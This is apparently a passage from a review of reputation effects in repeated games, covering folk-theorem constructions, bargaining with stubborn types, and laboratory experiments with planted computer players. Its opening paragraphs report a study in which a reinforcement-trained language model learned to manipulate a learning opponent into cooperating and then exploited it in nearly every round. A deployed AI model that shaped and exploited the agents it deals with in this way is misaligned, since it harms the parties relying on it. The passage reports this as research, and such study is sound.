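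The shaper also led its opponent to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma where Garcia Segura and colleagues had changed the shaper's payoffs to make mutual cooperation its best outcome. But in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated just enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then slowly cooperated less until it was exploiting the opponent in almost every round.

A no-regret learner would have lost less badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection gives a higher payoff against any move, so such a learner would soon defect almost all the time and hold the shaper's payoff to about 1 per round. In matching pennies, the shaper chose heads and tails about equally often, so against those choices the opponent could have averaged about 0 by always choosing heads. The experiment shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can leave a language model far short of the no-regret standard.

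The shaper did about as well when its opponents started out more cooperative or less cooperative. A learner that saw extra information about past moves but updated after every game did not gain the same advantage, so the advantage did not come from the information alone. But each shaper trained alongside the opponent it was later tested against, so it is unclear how it would do against an unfamiliar learner. The experiment also used only one small model and games with two actions, and the players did not talk to each other.

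The result applies to models that continue to train on their interactions. If a model's weights are fixed, a shaper could still find and exploit a weakness in its strategy, but could not train it to develop a new weakness.

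## Why it matters which types are thought possible

Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee for a patient firm holds even when many other types are possible, but it relies on customers who buy only once. When both players care about the future, the outcome depends much more on which types they consider possible, and a theorist who can choose those types freely can produce almost any outcome.

### Almost any outcome

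Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, studied two players who repeat a game many times. Their result covers any pair of average payoffs that the game allows, as long as each player gets more than they could guarantee themselves against a hostile opponent. They proved that for any such pair and any small probability ε, there is a type such that, if each player has that type with probability ε and is otherwise ordinary, a long enough game has a sequential equilibrium with average payoffs within ε of that pair.

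The simplest construction works in the prisoner's dilemma. The committed type follows a plan until somebody departs from it, and then defects until the end. Say that the plan is for both to cooperate, with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −1 as before. An ordinary player who departs gets at most 1.5 and then 0 in every later round. With *n* rounds left, a player who keeps to the plan gets *n* if the partner is committed, and at worst loses 1 if the partner is ordinary. Keeping to the plan is therefore better if

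$$\varepsilon n-(1-\varepsilon)\geq 1.5,$$

which at ε = 1% means that at least 249 rounds remain.

The plan can favor one player. Suppose it is a five-round cycle in which both players cooperate three times, and then Row defects twice while Column goes on cooperating. Row averages 1.2 per round and Column 0.2. If enough rounds remain, Column still does better by keeping to this cycle, because departing from it leads to 0 per round. A 1% doubt can therefore support either equal cooperation or the exploitation of one player by the other, depending on which plan the committed type follows.

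This construction covers outcomes that both players prefer to an equilibrium of the single round. In some games the players can push each other's payoffs below those of that equilibrium, which makes more outcomes possible but requires a more elaborate type. For most of the game, any departure from the plan triggers a fixed number of rounds in which both players hold each other's payoffs down, and then they return to the plan. These punishments can hurt the punisher too, so ordinary players would skip them near the end, and the arrangement would unravel by backward induction.

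The committed type prevents this by changing how it plays in a final stretch of the game. It plays an equilibrium of the single round there, unless its opponent departed from the plan in a short stretch just before, in which case it punishes the opponent until the game ends. If the final stretch is long enough, a small chance of meeting such a type deters ordinary players from departing. Neither stretch has to grow with the game, so in a very long game the chosen outcome takes up almost all the rounds.

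Fudenberg and Maskin had to choose beliefs as well as types. If a player departs from the plan in the stretch before the ending, the opponent must conclude that this player is the committed type, and the theorem fails if the opponent concludes the opposite. David Kreps objected that an ordinary player has more reason to depart from an odd plan than a type that prefers the plan does. Fudenberg and Maskin replied with a version in which the committed type occasionally moves at random in that stretch, so a departure is evidence that the player is the committed type.

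The theorem means that a small doubt about rationality predicts very little until someone specifies which irrational types are possible. Once the types are fixed, the theory can be precise. For example, Kreps and colleagues' bounds for tit-for-tat hold in every sequential equilibrium. Critics who complain that theorists add types by hand are therefore right that the choice matters, but Fudenberg and Maskin suggest judging an outcome by how believable the type behind it is. Many people might play tit-for-tat, but few would follow a five-round cycle in which they let a partner exploit them twice. This test works less well for bots, because a programmer could write either rule in a few lines.

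### A reputation that drives customers away

Customers' fear of bad types can also ruin an honest player. In *Bad Reputation* (2003), Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki describe a mechanic whose customers cannot tell what their cars need. Each car is equally likely to need a new engine or a tune-up. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, but a bad one replaces every engine. Customers come one at a time and see the mechanic's past repairs, but not which repairs those cars needed.

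Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to both the motorist and a good mechanic, and the wrong repair is worth −2 to both. If good mechanics are honest, a motorist expects 1 from a good mechanic and −0.5 from a bad one, so motorists hire a mechanic as long as the chance that he is bad is at most two-thirds. Each engine replacement doubles the odds that he is bad, because a bad mechanic always replaces the engine and an honest good one does so half the time.

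Suppose the chance that he is bad is just above one half, and the next car needs a new engine. If a good mechanic replaces the engine, he earns 1, but the chance that he is bad rises above two-thirds and nobody hires him again. If he does a useless tune-up instead, he loses 2 but proves that he is good, since a bad mechanic never does tune-ups. If motorists then keep hiring him, he earns 1 on every later car. He prefers the useless tune-up if he values the next job at more than 75% of the current one.

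Motorists can work this out, and because a mechanic who does only tune-ups is wrong half the time, they stop hiring him once the chance that he is bad exceeds one half, rather than two-thirds. This lower limit creates the same problem for a mechanic whose chance of being bad is just above one-third, so the limit falls to one-third, then one-fifth, then one-ninth, and so on. In the end nobody hires a patient mechanic, however small the chance that he is bad. An impatient one would do the right repair and keep his customers for a while.

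Ely and Välimäki proved that a good mechanic's payoff approaches zero in every equilibrium as he becomes more patient. He loses out because he wants to look different from the bad type and his customers care only about their own cars. If the same motorist keeps coming back, the two can avoid this loss, because she may accept some risk now to learn which type he is.

### Bargaining with someone who may never give in

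In bargaining, an ordinary player wants to look like the unreasonable type. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) analyzes what happens when each side might be stubborn. A stubborn type always demands the same share, accepts any offer of at least that share, and rejects anything less.

Suppose players *i* and *j* demand shares αᵢ and αⱼ of a surplus, and the demands add up to more than the whole. Player *i* has a reputation *zᵢ* for being stubborn and discounts later payoffs at a rate *rᵢ*. An ordinary player who proposes a compromise reveals that they are ordinary. Abreu and Gul proved that if the players can make offers very often, a player who reveals this will give in almost at once to an opponent who may still be stubborn. Each ordinary player therefore only has to decide when to give in.

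Neither can plan to give in at a predictable moment, because the other would just wait for it. So each gives in at random, at a rate that leaves the other barely willing to wait. If *j* gives in now, *j* gets 1 − αᵢ. Waiting costs *j* a fraction *rⱼ* of this amount per unit of time. If *i* gives in meanwhile, *j* gets αⱼ, which is better by αᵢ + αⱼ − 1. The cost and the expected gain are equal if *i* gives in at the rate

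$$\lambda_i=\frac{r_j(1-\alpha_i)}{\alpha_i+\alpha_j-1}.$$

A stubborn player never gives in, so holding out makes a player look more stubborn. If *i* does not give in at the very start, Bayes' rule raises *i*'s reputation to *zᵢ*e^(λᵢ*t*) after time *t*. It reaches certainty at

$$T_i=\frac{-\ln z_i}{\lambda_i}.$$

In equilibrium, both reputations must reach certainty at the same moment. Suppose *i*'s reached it first. An ordinary *j* would then give in at once, since waiting would be pointless. But *i* would expect this and stop giving in just before that moment, so the rates above could not hold.

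The player with the longer time therefore has to catch up, and can do so only by sometimes giving in at the very start. If that player is *i*, the probability of giving in at once is

$$1-z_i\,e^{\lambda_i T_j}.$$

For example, suppose Ann and Bob bargain over $100. Ann is stubborn with probability 10% and Bob with probability 1%. Both demand $60 and discount at 5% per week, so each gives in at a rate of 10% per week. The first row of the table shows this case, and each other row changes one thing about Ann.

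| Case | Ann's reputation reaches certainty after | Bob's, if he does not give in at the start | Who gives in at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand $60 and discount at 5% | 23 weeks | 46 weeks | Bob, with probability 90% |
| Ann discounts at 10% | 23 weeks | 23 weeks | Nobody |
| Ann demands $80 | 92 weeks | 92 weeks | Nobody |

In the first case, Bob's reputation jumps from 1% to 10% if he does not give in at once, and the two are then evenly matched for up to 23 weeks. An ordinary Ann can expect $58, because there is a 90% chance that Bob gives in at once and she gets $60, and otherwise she can expect the $40 she could get by giving in. An ordinary Bob can expect $40.

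If Ann is twice as impatient, she loses her whole advantage. Bob has to give in faster to keep her willing to wait, so his reputation grows faster too. She also loses it if she demands $80, because that leaves Bob so little to lose by waiting that she can give in only slowly. The contest can then last four times as long. Greed is therefore a weakness in this model, unless the opponent thinks greedy types are much more common than moderate ones.

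When several stubborn types are possible, ordinary players choose which to imitate. A demand becomes less convincing as more ordinary players make it, so they spread their choices until all the demands they use are equally profitable.

The delay can waste part of the surplus. If both sides have the same reputation and discount rate and each demands 60%, ordinary players can expect only 40% each. But Abreu and Gul show that delay disappears as both reputations shrink towards zero at a similar pace. In that limit, if many different demands are possible, the players divide the surplus in inverse proportion to their discount rates. If Ann's discount rate is 10% and Bob's is 5%, Ann gets about a third and Bob about two-thirds.

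This prediction is much sharper than Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem would suggest, because it does not depend on how likely each demand is. It does depend on the types being simple. Abreu and Gul mention a type that demands a certain share but would accept 80% of it. An opponent might then reveal itself by offering that 80%, and the result could again depend on who makes offers and when. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* finds that, when the bargaining deadline is uncertain, types with fixed demands lead to the same division however impatient each side is, but types with more complicated demands lead to a different division, even if both kinds are very rare.

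### Stubborn computers in the laboratory

In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested this model by adding stubborn computers to a group of human subjects. Subjects imitated the computers, but they made aggressive demands more often and held out longer than the theory predicts. An earlier draft with fewer sessions, *Bargaining and Reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2008), describes the design and reports detailed numbers.

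Students at New York University played 15 rounds, each against a randomly chosen opponent. In each round, each player demanded a share of 30 points, which gave them chances in a lottery. If the two demands added up to more than 30, both players waited until one gave in, while the points shrank by about 1% per second. In one treatment, two computers joined 14 students. The computers always demanded 20 points and never gave in. The students knew this, and they knew how likely they were to meet a computer.

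| Demand | Students without computers | Students with computers that demand 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0% | 10.6% |
| 15 | 33.1% | 14.3% |
| 20 | 6.9% | 34.9% |

Demands for 20 became five times as common. Demands for 10 also rose, which the model does not predict. A player who asks for 10 can settle immediately with one who asks for 20, and some students apparently preferred this small, certain share to a fight with an opponent that might be a computer.

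Under the theory, two students who both demand 20 should take at most 100 seconds on average to agree. They took 348 seconds, and after that long only 3% of the points are left. The player with the smaller demand should also give in faster, but in most pairings the player with the larger demand gave in more often. The main exception was 15 against 20 in sessions with computers, where the player who demanded 15 usually gave in.

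Embrey and colleagues suspected that students did not know which demands might come from a truly stubborn player, so they ran further sessions that allowed only a few demands, with one computer committed to each. Two students who both demanded 20 now took 103 or 107 seconds on average, depending on the version, which is close to the theoretical limit. This supports the idea that the model works better when everyone knows the possible types.

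Some errors remained. When students could demand only 15, 18 or 20, they chose 20 in 45% of cases and 18 in 9%, although the computers were equally likely to make either demand. This fits the model only if students thought stubborn people were more likely to insist on 20 than on 18, and the researchers saw no obvious reason for them to think so. When one computer demanded 8, only 5% of the students' demands were for 8, so they were not just copying any number a computer used.

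The draft contrasts these results with a trust-game experiment by Grosskopf and Sarin, in which reputation effects appeared more reliably when they called for an honest action than when they called for a dishonest one. In the bargaining game, students built a reputation for greed even though they could always propose an equal split.

### Walking away

In *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen, 2022), some subjects could leave the negotiation, unlike the students. This option should remove the reason to imitate a very greedy type. Robots demanded 70%, and anyone who walked away got a third of the surplus, so a rational player who believes the opponent is a robot walks away instead of accepting 30%. Someone who imitates the robot therefore gets a third at best. Ordinary players should reveal themselves and settle at once, with about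 53% going to the one who makes the first offer.

The experiment had four treatments, with and without robots and with and without the outside option. Players took turns making offers, and the surplus shrank by 10% after each round. With robots present, the outside option sharply reduced both imitation and delay, as the theory predicts. Without robots, it still reduced delay but did not change how often people made the aggressive demand. Heggedal and colleagues conclude that outside options stop imitation only if the players share a belief about what a stubborn type looks like.

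The subjects gained nothing overall because they walked away too often. Some gave up money to avoid an unequal deal, which Heggedal and colleagues attribute to a sense of fairness. Aggressive demands also remained common in later games, even without robots, so some subjects were probably stubborn themselves. In another treatment, subjects learned after each match whether their opponent had been a robot or a person. This could have embarrassed people who imitated robots, but they did so about as often.

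### When nobody can list the types

In both experiments the researchers could tell subjects what the computers would do. A negotiator who meets an unfamiliar program online usually does not know this. The program may always demand 70%, lower its demand every hour, accept 56% if someone offers it, or adapt to what the other side does. All four types can start with the same demand, but the best response to each is different.

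Bayes' rule can compare only the types on the negotiator's list. A missing type has a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. The negotiator could add a general category for "something else", but would then have to say how likely such an opponent is to hold out for another hour. Abreu and Gul's formulas can't be used to work this out, because they require a known probability for each possible demand.

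Wolitzky (2012), in *Reputational Bargaining With Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, asks what share of the surplus a player can guarantee without knowing the opponent's beliefs. Each side announces how it will bargain and may become committed to that announcement. The player knows that the opponent is rational, meaning that the opponent does as well as possible given some beliefs about the player. The player needs to know only that those beliefs allow for the possibility of commitment. A player who becomes committed with a probability of one in ten can guarantee 30% of the surplus, and a player with a probability of one in a thousand can still guarantee 13%.

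To get this guarantee, the player demands that share plus compensation for any delay. In a rough calculation, if both sides discount at rate *r* and Ann raises her demand from a share *u* at the start to *u*e^(*rt*) at time *t*, the deal is worth *u* to her in today's terms whenever Bob accepts.

Waiting costs Bob *r* per unit of time, partly because he discounts later payoffs and partly because Ann's demand is rising. If she gives in, the most he can gain is the share she was demanding. He will therefore hold out only if he expects her to give in at a rate of at least

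$$\frac{r}{u\,e^{rt}}.$$

Each moment that she does not give in makes him more confident that she is committed. If he is still waiting when her demand reaches the whole surplus, her reputation must have grown by a factor of at least e^(1/*u* − 1). But a reputation that starts at ε can grow by a factor of at most 1/ε. Setting the two equal gives

$$u=\frac{1}{1-\ln\varepsilon}.$$

This share is 30% for ε = 1/10 and 13% for ε = 1/1,000, matching Wolitzky's figures. Even at one in a million, it is about 7%. The share falls slowly because each tenfold drop in ε adds only the same fixed amount to the doubt Bob must wait through.

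In the earlier example, a 10% reputation was worth $58 to Ann, but that calculation used Bob's demand and his reputation for stubbornness, neither of which is needed for the guaranteed $30. In *Supplement to “Reputational Bargaining With Minimal Knowledge of Rationality”* (2012), Wolitzky shows that the result still holds if the players reason further about each other's rationality, or if they make frequent separate offers instead of bargaining in continuous time, but not if both changes are made together.

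The guarantee is also less useful against software, because it assumes a rational opponent who takes Ann's possible commitment into account. A script that never accepts less than 90% leaves her at most 10%, whatever she announces. A program that ignores announcements may not account for the possibility that she is committed.

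## What experiments with planted programs show about human play

Theorists have to assume which irrational types players think possible, but experimenters can control this by putting a program among the players and telling everyone how likely they are to meet it. The bargaining experiments did this with computers that made stubborn demands. Other researchers had already done something similar in games of cooperation and lending, to test whether people play differently when an irrational opponent becomes more likely.

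### A 50% chance of meeting tit-for-tat

Andreoni and Miller had each subject make 200 choices in the prisoner's dilemma under one of four conditions. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, report the design and the main results. (Embrey and Fréchette also worked on the bargaining experiment at New York University.)

| Condition | What subjects played | Chance that the opponent is a tit-for-tat program |
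|---|---|---|
| Partners | 20 games of ten rounds | None |
| Computer50 | 20 games of ten rounds | 50% |
| Computer0 | 20 games of ten rounds | 0.1% |
| Strangers | 200 games of one round | None |

In almost every round, subjects cooperated most in Computer50, then in Partners, then in Computer0, and least in Strangers. Only the difference between Partners and Computer0 was small enough to be due to chance. By the end of the session, cooperation in the three repeated conditions was above 60% in round one, stayed above 50% for at least six rounds, and fell below 10% in round ten. In Strangers, cooperation was below 30% in the last ten games.

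A rough calculation shows how the programs should have affected play. With the payoffs scaled as before, *a* was 2.67 and *b* was −1.33. Suppose a selfish subject expects every human to defect in every round. Cooperating until the opponent defects, and defecting in round ten regardless, earns 11.67 against the program and −1.33 against a human. Always defecting earns 2.67 against the program and 0 against a human. Cooperating is therefore better if the chance of meeting the program is above 13%. The chance was well above that in Computer50, at 50%, and far below it in Computer0, at 0.1%.

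The required chance of a program is lower if humans may imitate it. If the players move in turn and only the second mover might be a program, the first mover cooperates in the last round when the chance of a program is at least 4/7. The reasoning that solved the chain-store game lowers this threshold to (4/7)¹⁰, or about 0.4%, for the first of ten rounds. That is still above the 0.1% chance in Computer0, so the program can't explain why people cooperated there, or in Partners, where there was no program.

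Andreoni and Miller's explanation is "homemade altruism", a tendency to cooperate that people bring with them to the laboratory. Some Strangers were still cooperating after 200 one-round games, although they had no chance to build a reputation. Andreoni and Miller therefore called the reputations in the repeated games "well-deserved". They also found that subjects' beliefs about the share of altruists may have been accurate. If one person in five is inclined to cooperate, and plays something like tit-for-tat when the game is repeated, a selfish player has reason to cooperate even if no program is planted among the players.

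The comparison between Computer50 and the other conditions has a weakness, though. Tit-for-tat never defects first, so a willing subject will cooperate for longer with the program than with most people, whatever probability the instructions give. Round one best shows the effect of beliefs, because the opponent has not yet done anything. In that round Partners cooperated more than Computer50, reversing the order of the top two conditions. Subjects with a 50% chance of meeting the program still cooperated more in round one than those with a 0.1% chance, but part of their advantage in later rounds may come from a more cooperative opponent.

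Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *Conjecture, Uncertainty, and Cooperation in Prisoners-Dilemma Games*, found weaker support for the theory of Kreps and colleagues. They separately varied two doubts that the theory proposed, whether the opponent might play tit-for-tat and whether the opponent's payoffs really favoured defection. Each doubt raised cooperation only in fairly restricted situations. Subjects cooperated much more than the theory predicted, and they cooperated more when they were certain of the opponent's payoffs.

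Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma*, report that in Kahn and Murnighan's experiment, doubt about the opponent's payoffs increased cooperation among players for whom defection was not always the better choice. But the reputation theory's main claim is about players for whom defection is always better in a single round, and who cooperate only so that their opponent mistakes them for another type of player. Embrey and colleagues count the experiment as support for the theory, as they do Andreoni and Miller's, but Kahn and Murnighan's own summary is much less favorable.

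### Loans and price wars

In Camerer and Weigelt's 1988 lending game, some borrowers had "honest" payoffs. According to Cox and colleagues, play moved in the predicted direction. As the last loan approached, lenders became less willing to lend and borrowers more likely to default.

The exact frequencies did not match the theory unless lenders believed that 17% of the borrowers with ordinary payoffs would also prefer to repay. If the stated share of honest borrowers were 10%, for example, a lender with this belief would act as if it were about 25%. This is another homemade belief, and on its own it explains little, because Camerer and Weigelt chose the number to fit the data. They then ran new sessions in which no borrower had honest payoffs, and calculated what should happen if lenders still believed in the 17%. The results came surprisingly close to these predictions.

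Neral and Ochs (1992) repeated the game with different payoffs. Subjects again developed profitable relationships, but when the payoffs changed, their play moved in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction. Adding a homemade belief of 17% to the theory did not explain this result.

The theory makes some strange predictions about such changes, because a player who randomises has to keep the other player indifferent. In the chain-store game, the last competitor stays out with probability 1/*a* after a fight, where *a* is what the store gains from deterring it. If *a* falls from 2 to 1.25, this probability must rise from 50% to 80% to keep the store willing to fight, even though the competitor's own payoffs have not changed. It would be surprising if real people adjusted this way, but a reputation could still matter to them if they did not.

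Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) tested a chain-store game with experienced subjects. Cox and colleagues report that in this experiment, too, subjects departed from the theory in ways that homemade beliefs could not explain. The lending and entry experiments support the general idea that people respond to the possibility of an unusual type, but they do not support the precise probabilities in Kreps and Wilson's kind of equilibrium.

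### Cooperation that comes at the wrong time

In a sequential equilibrium, players understand the game from the start, so people should cooperate early and defect late even in their first ten-round game. Selten and Stoecker (1986) found that this pattern takes practice. Their subjects played 25 ten-round games, with a new opponent each time. In the first five games, both players cooperated and then both defected in 17.8% of the plays. In the last five, they did so in 95.6%.

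Subjects first learned to cooperate and only later discovered the advantage of defecting before the opponent. The average round in which they intended to defect fell from 9.2 in the 13th game to 7.4 in the 25th, although Selten and Stoecker had to infer some of these intentions from written comments, and the group of subjects they could use changed from game to game. A reputation theorist could explain the shift as people learning how common cooperative types are, but would have to add a theory of learning, which the original theory lacks.

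Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) tried to separate reputation from altruism in *Cooperation without Reputation*. Forty students played 20 one-round games, each against a different person. The order of the pairings ensured that nobody's choice could affect their later opponents, even through other players. Another 30 students each played some one-round games for practice, then two ten-round games.

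Students cooperated 38% of the time in the first ten one-round games and 22% in the last ten. Reputation can't explain this cooperation, since a one-round game has no later rounds in which a good reputation could help. Cooper and colleagues estimated that 12.5% of the students were altruists (those who cooperated more than half the time) and attributed the rest of the cooperation to errors by selfish players. Their model predicted that both players would defect in 60.6% of the later games, and both did in 62%.

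In the ten-round games, students cooperated 52% of the time in the first game and 57% in the second. If only altruists cooperated, cooperation would last beyond the first round only when two of them met. More than half of all choices in rounds two to nine were cooperative, so over 70% of students would have to be altruists. But with that many altruists, a selfish player would do better to imitate them, so altruism alone can't explain the cooperation.

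The reputation model did not fit either:

| | Reputation model | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in round 1 | almost 70% | fairly close to the model |
| Cooperation in round 5 | below 10% | above 50% |
| Cooperation in round 9 | low | above 50% |
| Cooperation in round 10 by selfish players | none | 14 of all 60 choices were cooperative |

In the model, selfish players must drop out early, because otherwise continued cooperation would not make a player look more altruistic. The students instead kept cooperating until near the end. Only three of 30 pairs played fully consistently with the model.

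Few pairs could pass the strict test behind that last figure under any theory, because players make errors. In the one-round games, selfish players erred about 14% of the time, and a pair that erred at this rate in each of its 20 choices would avoid every error only about 5% of the time. The gap between 10% and 50% in the middle rounds is much harder to explain by error. Cooper and colleagues also considered a mixture of altruists and selfish imitators, which fitted about 30% of the pairs but still got the timing wrong. They suggest that a different kind of irrational type might do better. This is possible, since Fudenberg and Maskin showed that the choice of type can greatly affect the outcome.

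### Showing people the record

Cox and colleagues present the most direct challenge. Their subjects played five ten-round games in which one player moved first and the other then responded, with the same payoffs as Andreoni and Miller's. They then played five more games against new opponents, and in one treatment the first mover could see how the second mover had played in the first five. During the first five games, subjects knew that an optional second experiment would follow but not what it would involve, so they had no reason to try to make their records look good.

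A selfish player who had cheated near the end of an earlier game could no longer pass for a tit-for-tat player. According to the theory, the first mover should distrust such a player from round one, but overall cooperation went up. First movers placed more trust in players with cooperative records, without placing less in those with uncooperative ones. Even first movers who had rarely cooperated before became more trusting, including some whose new opponents had fairly poor records.

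Cox and colleagues conclude that reputation cannot explain cooperation here. They propose instead that players expect an opponent to play tit-for-tat up to some round and then defect. Players guess that round, using the opponent's record if they have it, but do not work out how the opponent will respond to their guess. A player who thinks every stopping round is equally likely will cooperate until the second-to-last round. Learning that an opponent usually defects in round nine can then be good news, because it means eight rounds of cooperation.

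The experiment clearly rejects the version of the reputation explanation in which players imitate a type that plays tit-for-tat for all ten rounds. It is weaker evidence against reputation in general, because a player who always cooperates until round eight and then defects may also be a commitment type, like a script written to switch at that point. A record of cheating in round nine doesn't damage a reputation for being that type, and may even strengthen it. Anyone defending the reputation explanation would still have to explain why poor records did no harm.

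### Learning when to stop

The effect of experience also differed between experiments. Selten and Stoecker's subjects planned to defect earlier as they gained experience. In Andreoni and Miller's Partners and Computer50 conditions, the first defection shifted later, from an average of before round two in the first game to after round five in the last.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, found that both trends can come from the same process. They reanalysed the choices of 340 subjects in five earlier experiments and ran a new one in which people played up to 30 games of four or eight rounds. Beginners often switched back and forth between cooperation and defection. With practice, most settled on a threshold strategy, cooperating until a chosen round as long as the other player did, and defecting from then on. In games of eight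 or more rounds, such strategies fitted less than half of play in the first game, but more than 75% by the last game in all treatments but one.

If a player always plans to defect in round six but at first sometimes defects by accident in round two, the average round of first defection will rise as the accidents stop. Embrey and colleagues therefore looked at pairs in which both players cooperated in round one. Among these pairs, the first defection came earlier with experience. In the eight-round game most favourable to cooperation, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved earlier by about one round for every ten games, while cooperation in round one rose to nearly 90%.

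The payoffs show why this is slow. In that game, *a* was 2 and *b* was −1.42. Against an opponent who will first defect in round seven, a player earns 7 by defecting in round six, and 6 by defecting in round five or round seven. Defecting one round before the opponent therefore gains only 1, and the best round is hard to find because opponents differ in when they first defect.

Embrey and colleagues also asked why people cooperate more in longer games. One answer is that backward induction takes more steps, but another is that there is more to gain. Against someone who either always defects or cooperates until the other defects, it pays to start by cooperating if the chance of meeting the cooperative kind is at least

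$$\frac{-b}{N-a-b}.$$

This is about 41% for a four-round game with the favourable payoffs. Embrey and colleagues chose less favourable payoffs for an eight-round game so that it required the same chance. Subjects cooperated in round one about equally often in both games, mostly between 40% and 60% of the time, so the extra steps of backward induction made no visible difference.

To see where learning would lead, Embrey and colleagues fitted a model to each subject. It gives every strategy *k* a weight, β, for how likely the subject thinks it is that the next opponent will use it. After each game, the old weights shrink and the strategy that best fits the last opponent gains one:

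$$\beta_{k,t+1}=\theta\,\beta_{k,t}+L_{k,t},$$

where *L* is 1 for that strategy and 0 for the others (ties divide it), and θ is how much of the past the subject remembers. The subject then tends to choose the strategy with the highest expected payoff, with some random error. In simulations of the favourable eight-round game, cooperation in round one could stay above 80% long after a real session would have ended, although it was still slowly falling at game 1,000. In the other three games it soon dropped below 10%.

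Bereby-Meyer and Roth (2006) provide separate evidence for learning. They randomised the payoffs from each choice but kept the averages the same. This slowed the usual shift towards cooperating more early in a game and less at the end, although it should not affect someone who only maximises the average payoff.

The learning and reputation explanations overlap. The weights in the learning model are beliefs about what kind of player the opponent is. A selfish player who thinks the opponent may be a conditional cooperator will cooperate early and defect late, which is a threshold strategy. The main difference is that the learning model doesn't assume these beliefs are correct from the first game. It also explains the slow changes that the equilibrium theory cannot.

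Embrey and colleagues tested whether cooperative types keep cooperation going by removing the most cooperative subjects from their simulations. Cooperation then broke down slightly faster, which suggests that meeting such people has a limited effect on later learning. The result is weaker evidence about the effect of expecting to meet them, because the remaining simulated players started with beliefs estimated from the real subjects.

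### Beliefs that nobody planted

Experiments with planted programs show that people respond to the possibility of an irrational opponent, at least when the experimenter tells them about it and the chance is high enough. This does not establish that people who are told nothing about programs or special payoffs think about irrational types at all, or that they try to be mistaken for one.

Some people cooperate for strategic reasons. Reuben and Suetens (2012) let second movers make one choice in case the current round was the last and another in case the game continued. A selfish player who only wants to keep the first mover's trust will cooperate if the game continues and defect if it does not. Between a third and two-thirds of the second movers who cooperated did this. The rest also cooperated in the last round, so strategic players could pass for real reciprocators in earlier rounds.

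Real cooperators may also be more common than the small probabilities in the theory suggest. Mao and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. The first defection came in earlier rounds as the first week went on, and then its timing mostly stabilized. About 40% of the players never defected first, even though this cost them a significant amount of money. Confusion is an unlikely explanation, because they kept doing this through four weeks of practice.

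None of this shows what the selfish players were thinking. Kagel and McGee came closer by having teams of two play each other and reading the messages teammates exchanged. The teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect and planned to defect one round earlier, but they did not seem to consider that their opponents might be planning the same thing. Cox and colleagues report that the messages contained no sign that anyone was trying to imitate an irrational player or asking what the opponents believed about them.

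The messages do not rule out reputation, because a team can keep an opponent's trust without describing it that way. But they fit a simpler explanation, that people expect cooperation to last for a while because it usually does. Researchers could test this by asking subjects, before anyone mentions a program, how likely the next opponent is to cooperate in the last round, and then checking whether those who give higher numbers cooperate for longer.

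## How people play when they know or suspect that the opponent is a machine

In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, subjects who might meet a program knew that it would play tit-for-tat. Outside a laboratory, people who deal with software usually have to guess how it will play, and they may not even know that their opponent is a machine.

### Knowing the rule

Someone who knows the opponent's rule only has to work out the best reply. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, tested whether people can do this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their subjects knew that the opponent was a program playing Grim, a strategy that cooperates until the other player first defects and then defects for the rest of the game. They also knew the fixed probability δ that the game would continue after each round.

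With the payoffs scaled as before, *a* was 2. A subject who always cooperates earns 1 in each round, and the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). A subject who defects at once earns 2 and then nothing. Cooperating is therefore better if

$$\frac{1}{1-\delta}>2,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta>\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The chance of another round never changes, so whichever action is better in round one stays better throughout. Subjects had to pass a quiz on the rules before playing, and the screen showed them the program's next move before each choice.

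One hundred students and 149 online workers each played 24 games, making 48 choices in all. Another 101 students later played longer games, with 99 choices each. Only 2% of the first group of students, 1% of the online workers and 3% of the later students made the best choice every time.

Perfection is a harsh standard, since even someone who errs in only 5% of choices would get through 48 of them without a mistake only about 9% of the time. But the first group of students made the best choice only about 65% of the time, compared with the 50% they would have got by tossing a coin.

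Some choices are hard to explain as anything but mistakes. Just over half the people in the first two groups, and about three-fifths of the later students, cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game. By then the program was certain to defect, so cooperating earned them 15 points when defecting would have earned 30. A few may have pressed the wrong key or wanted to check that the program would keep defecting. But about a quarter of the first students did it in at least three of the 13 games where they could. People who scored higher on a short test of careful reasoning did it less often, which suggests inattention.

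Many subjects also cooperated for a few rounds and then defected in what they seem to have guessed was the last one. Duffy and colleagues call this "end-timing". It is a form of the gambler's fallacy, because a game that has gone on for a while is no more likely to stop than one that has just begun. Among the first students, it rose with practice, from 10% of games in the first half of the session to 14% in the second. The program never defected first, so these subjects can't have been trying to defect before their partner did, as they might have been if they were playing another person.

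Knowing the rule did help. In round one, 10% of the first students cooperated when δ was 0.1 and 76% did when it was 0.7. Duffy and colleagues estimate that, among inexperienced people playing each other, the same change would raise cooperation only from 46% to 56%. The students did worst when δ was 0.4. More than half cooperated, although defecting was worth only slightly more, at an average of 140 points compared with 125.

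This is a problem for theories in which ordinary players exploit a known type. In a game of known length, the best reply to either Grim or tit-for-tat is to defect only in the last round. Duffy and colleagues did not test such a game, but if so few people find the best reply when they know the rule for certain, many are unlikely to find it when they also have to weigh a 10% chance of facing a program against a 90% chance of facing a person.

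However, a player can have an incentive to imitate a committed type even if the opponent's replies are imperfect. Suppose again that *a* = 1.5, and that Column is cooperating now. An ordinary Row gives up 0.5 by cooperating for one more round, and gains 1.5 if Column is still cooperating in the next. Imitation is worthwhile if the chance that Column will still be cooperating is above one third. So the evidence counts against the exact equilibrium more than against the basic motive to imitate.

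### Knowing only that it is a machine

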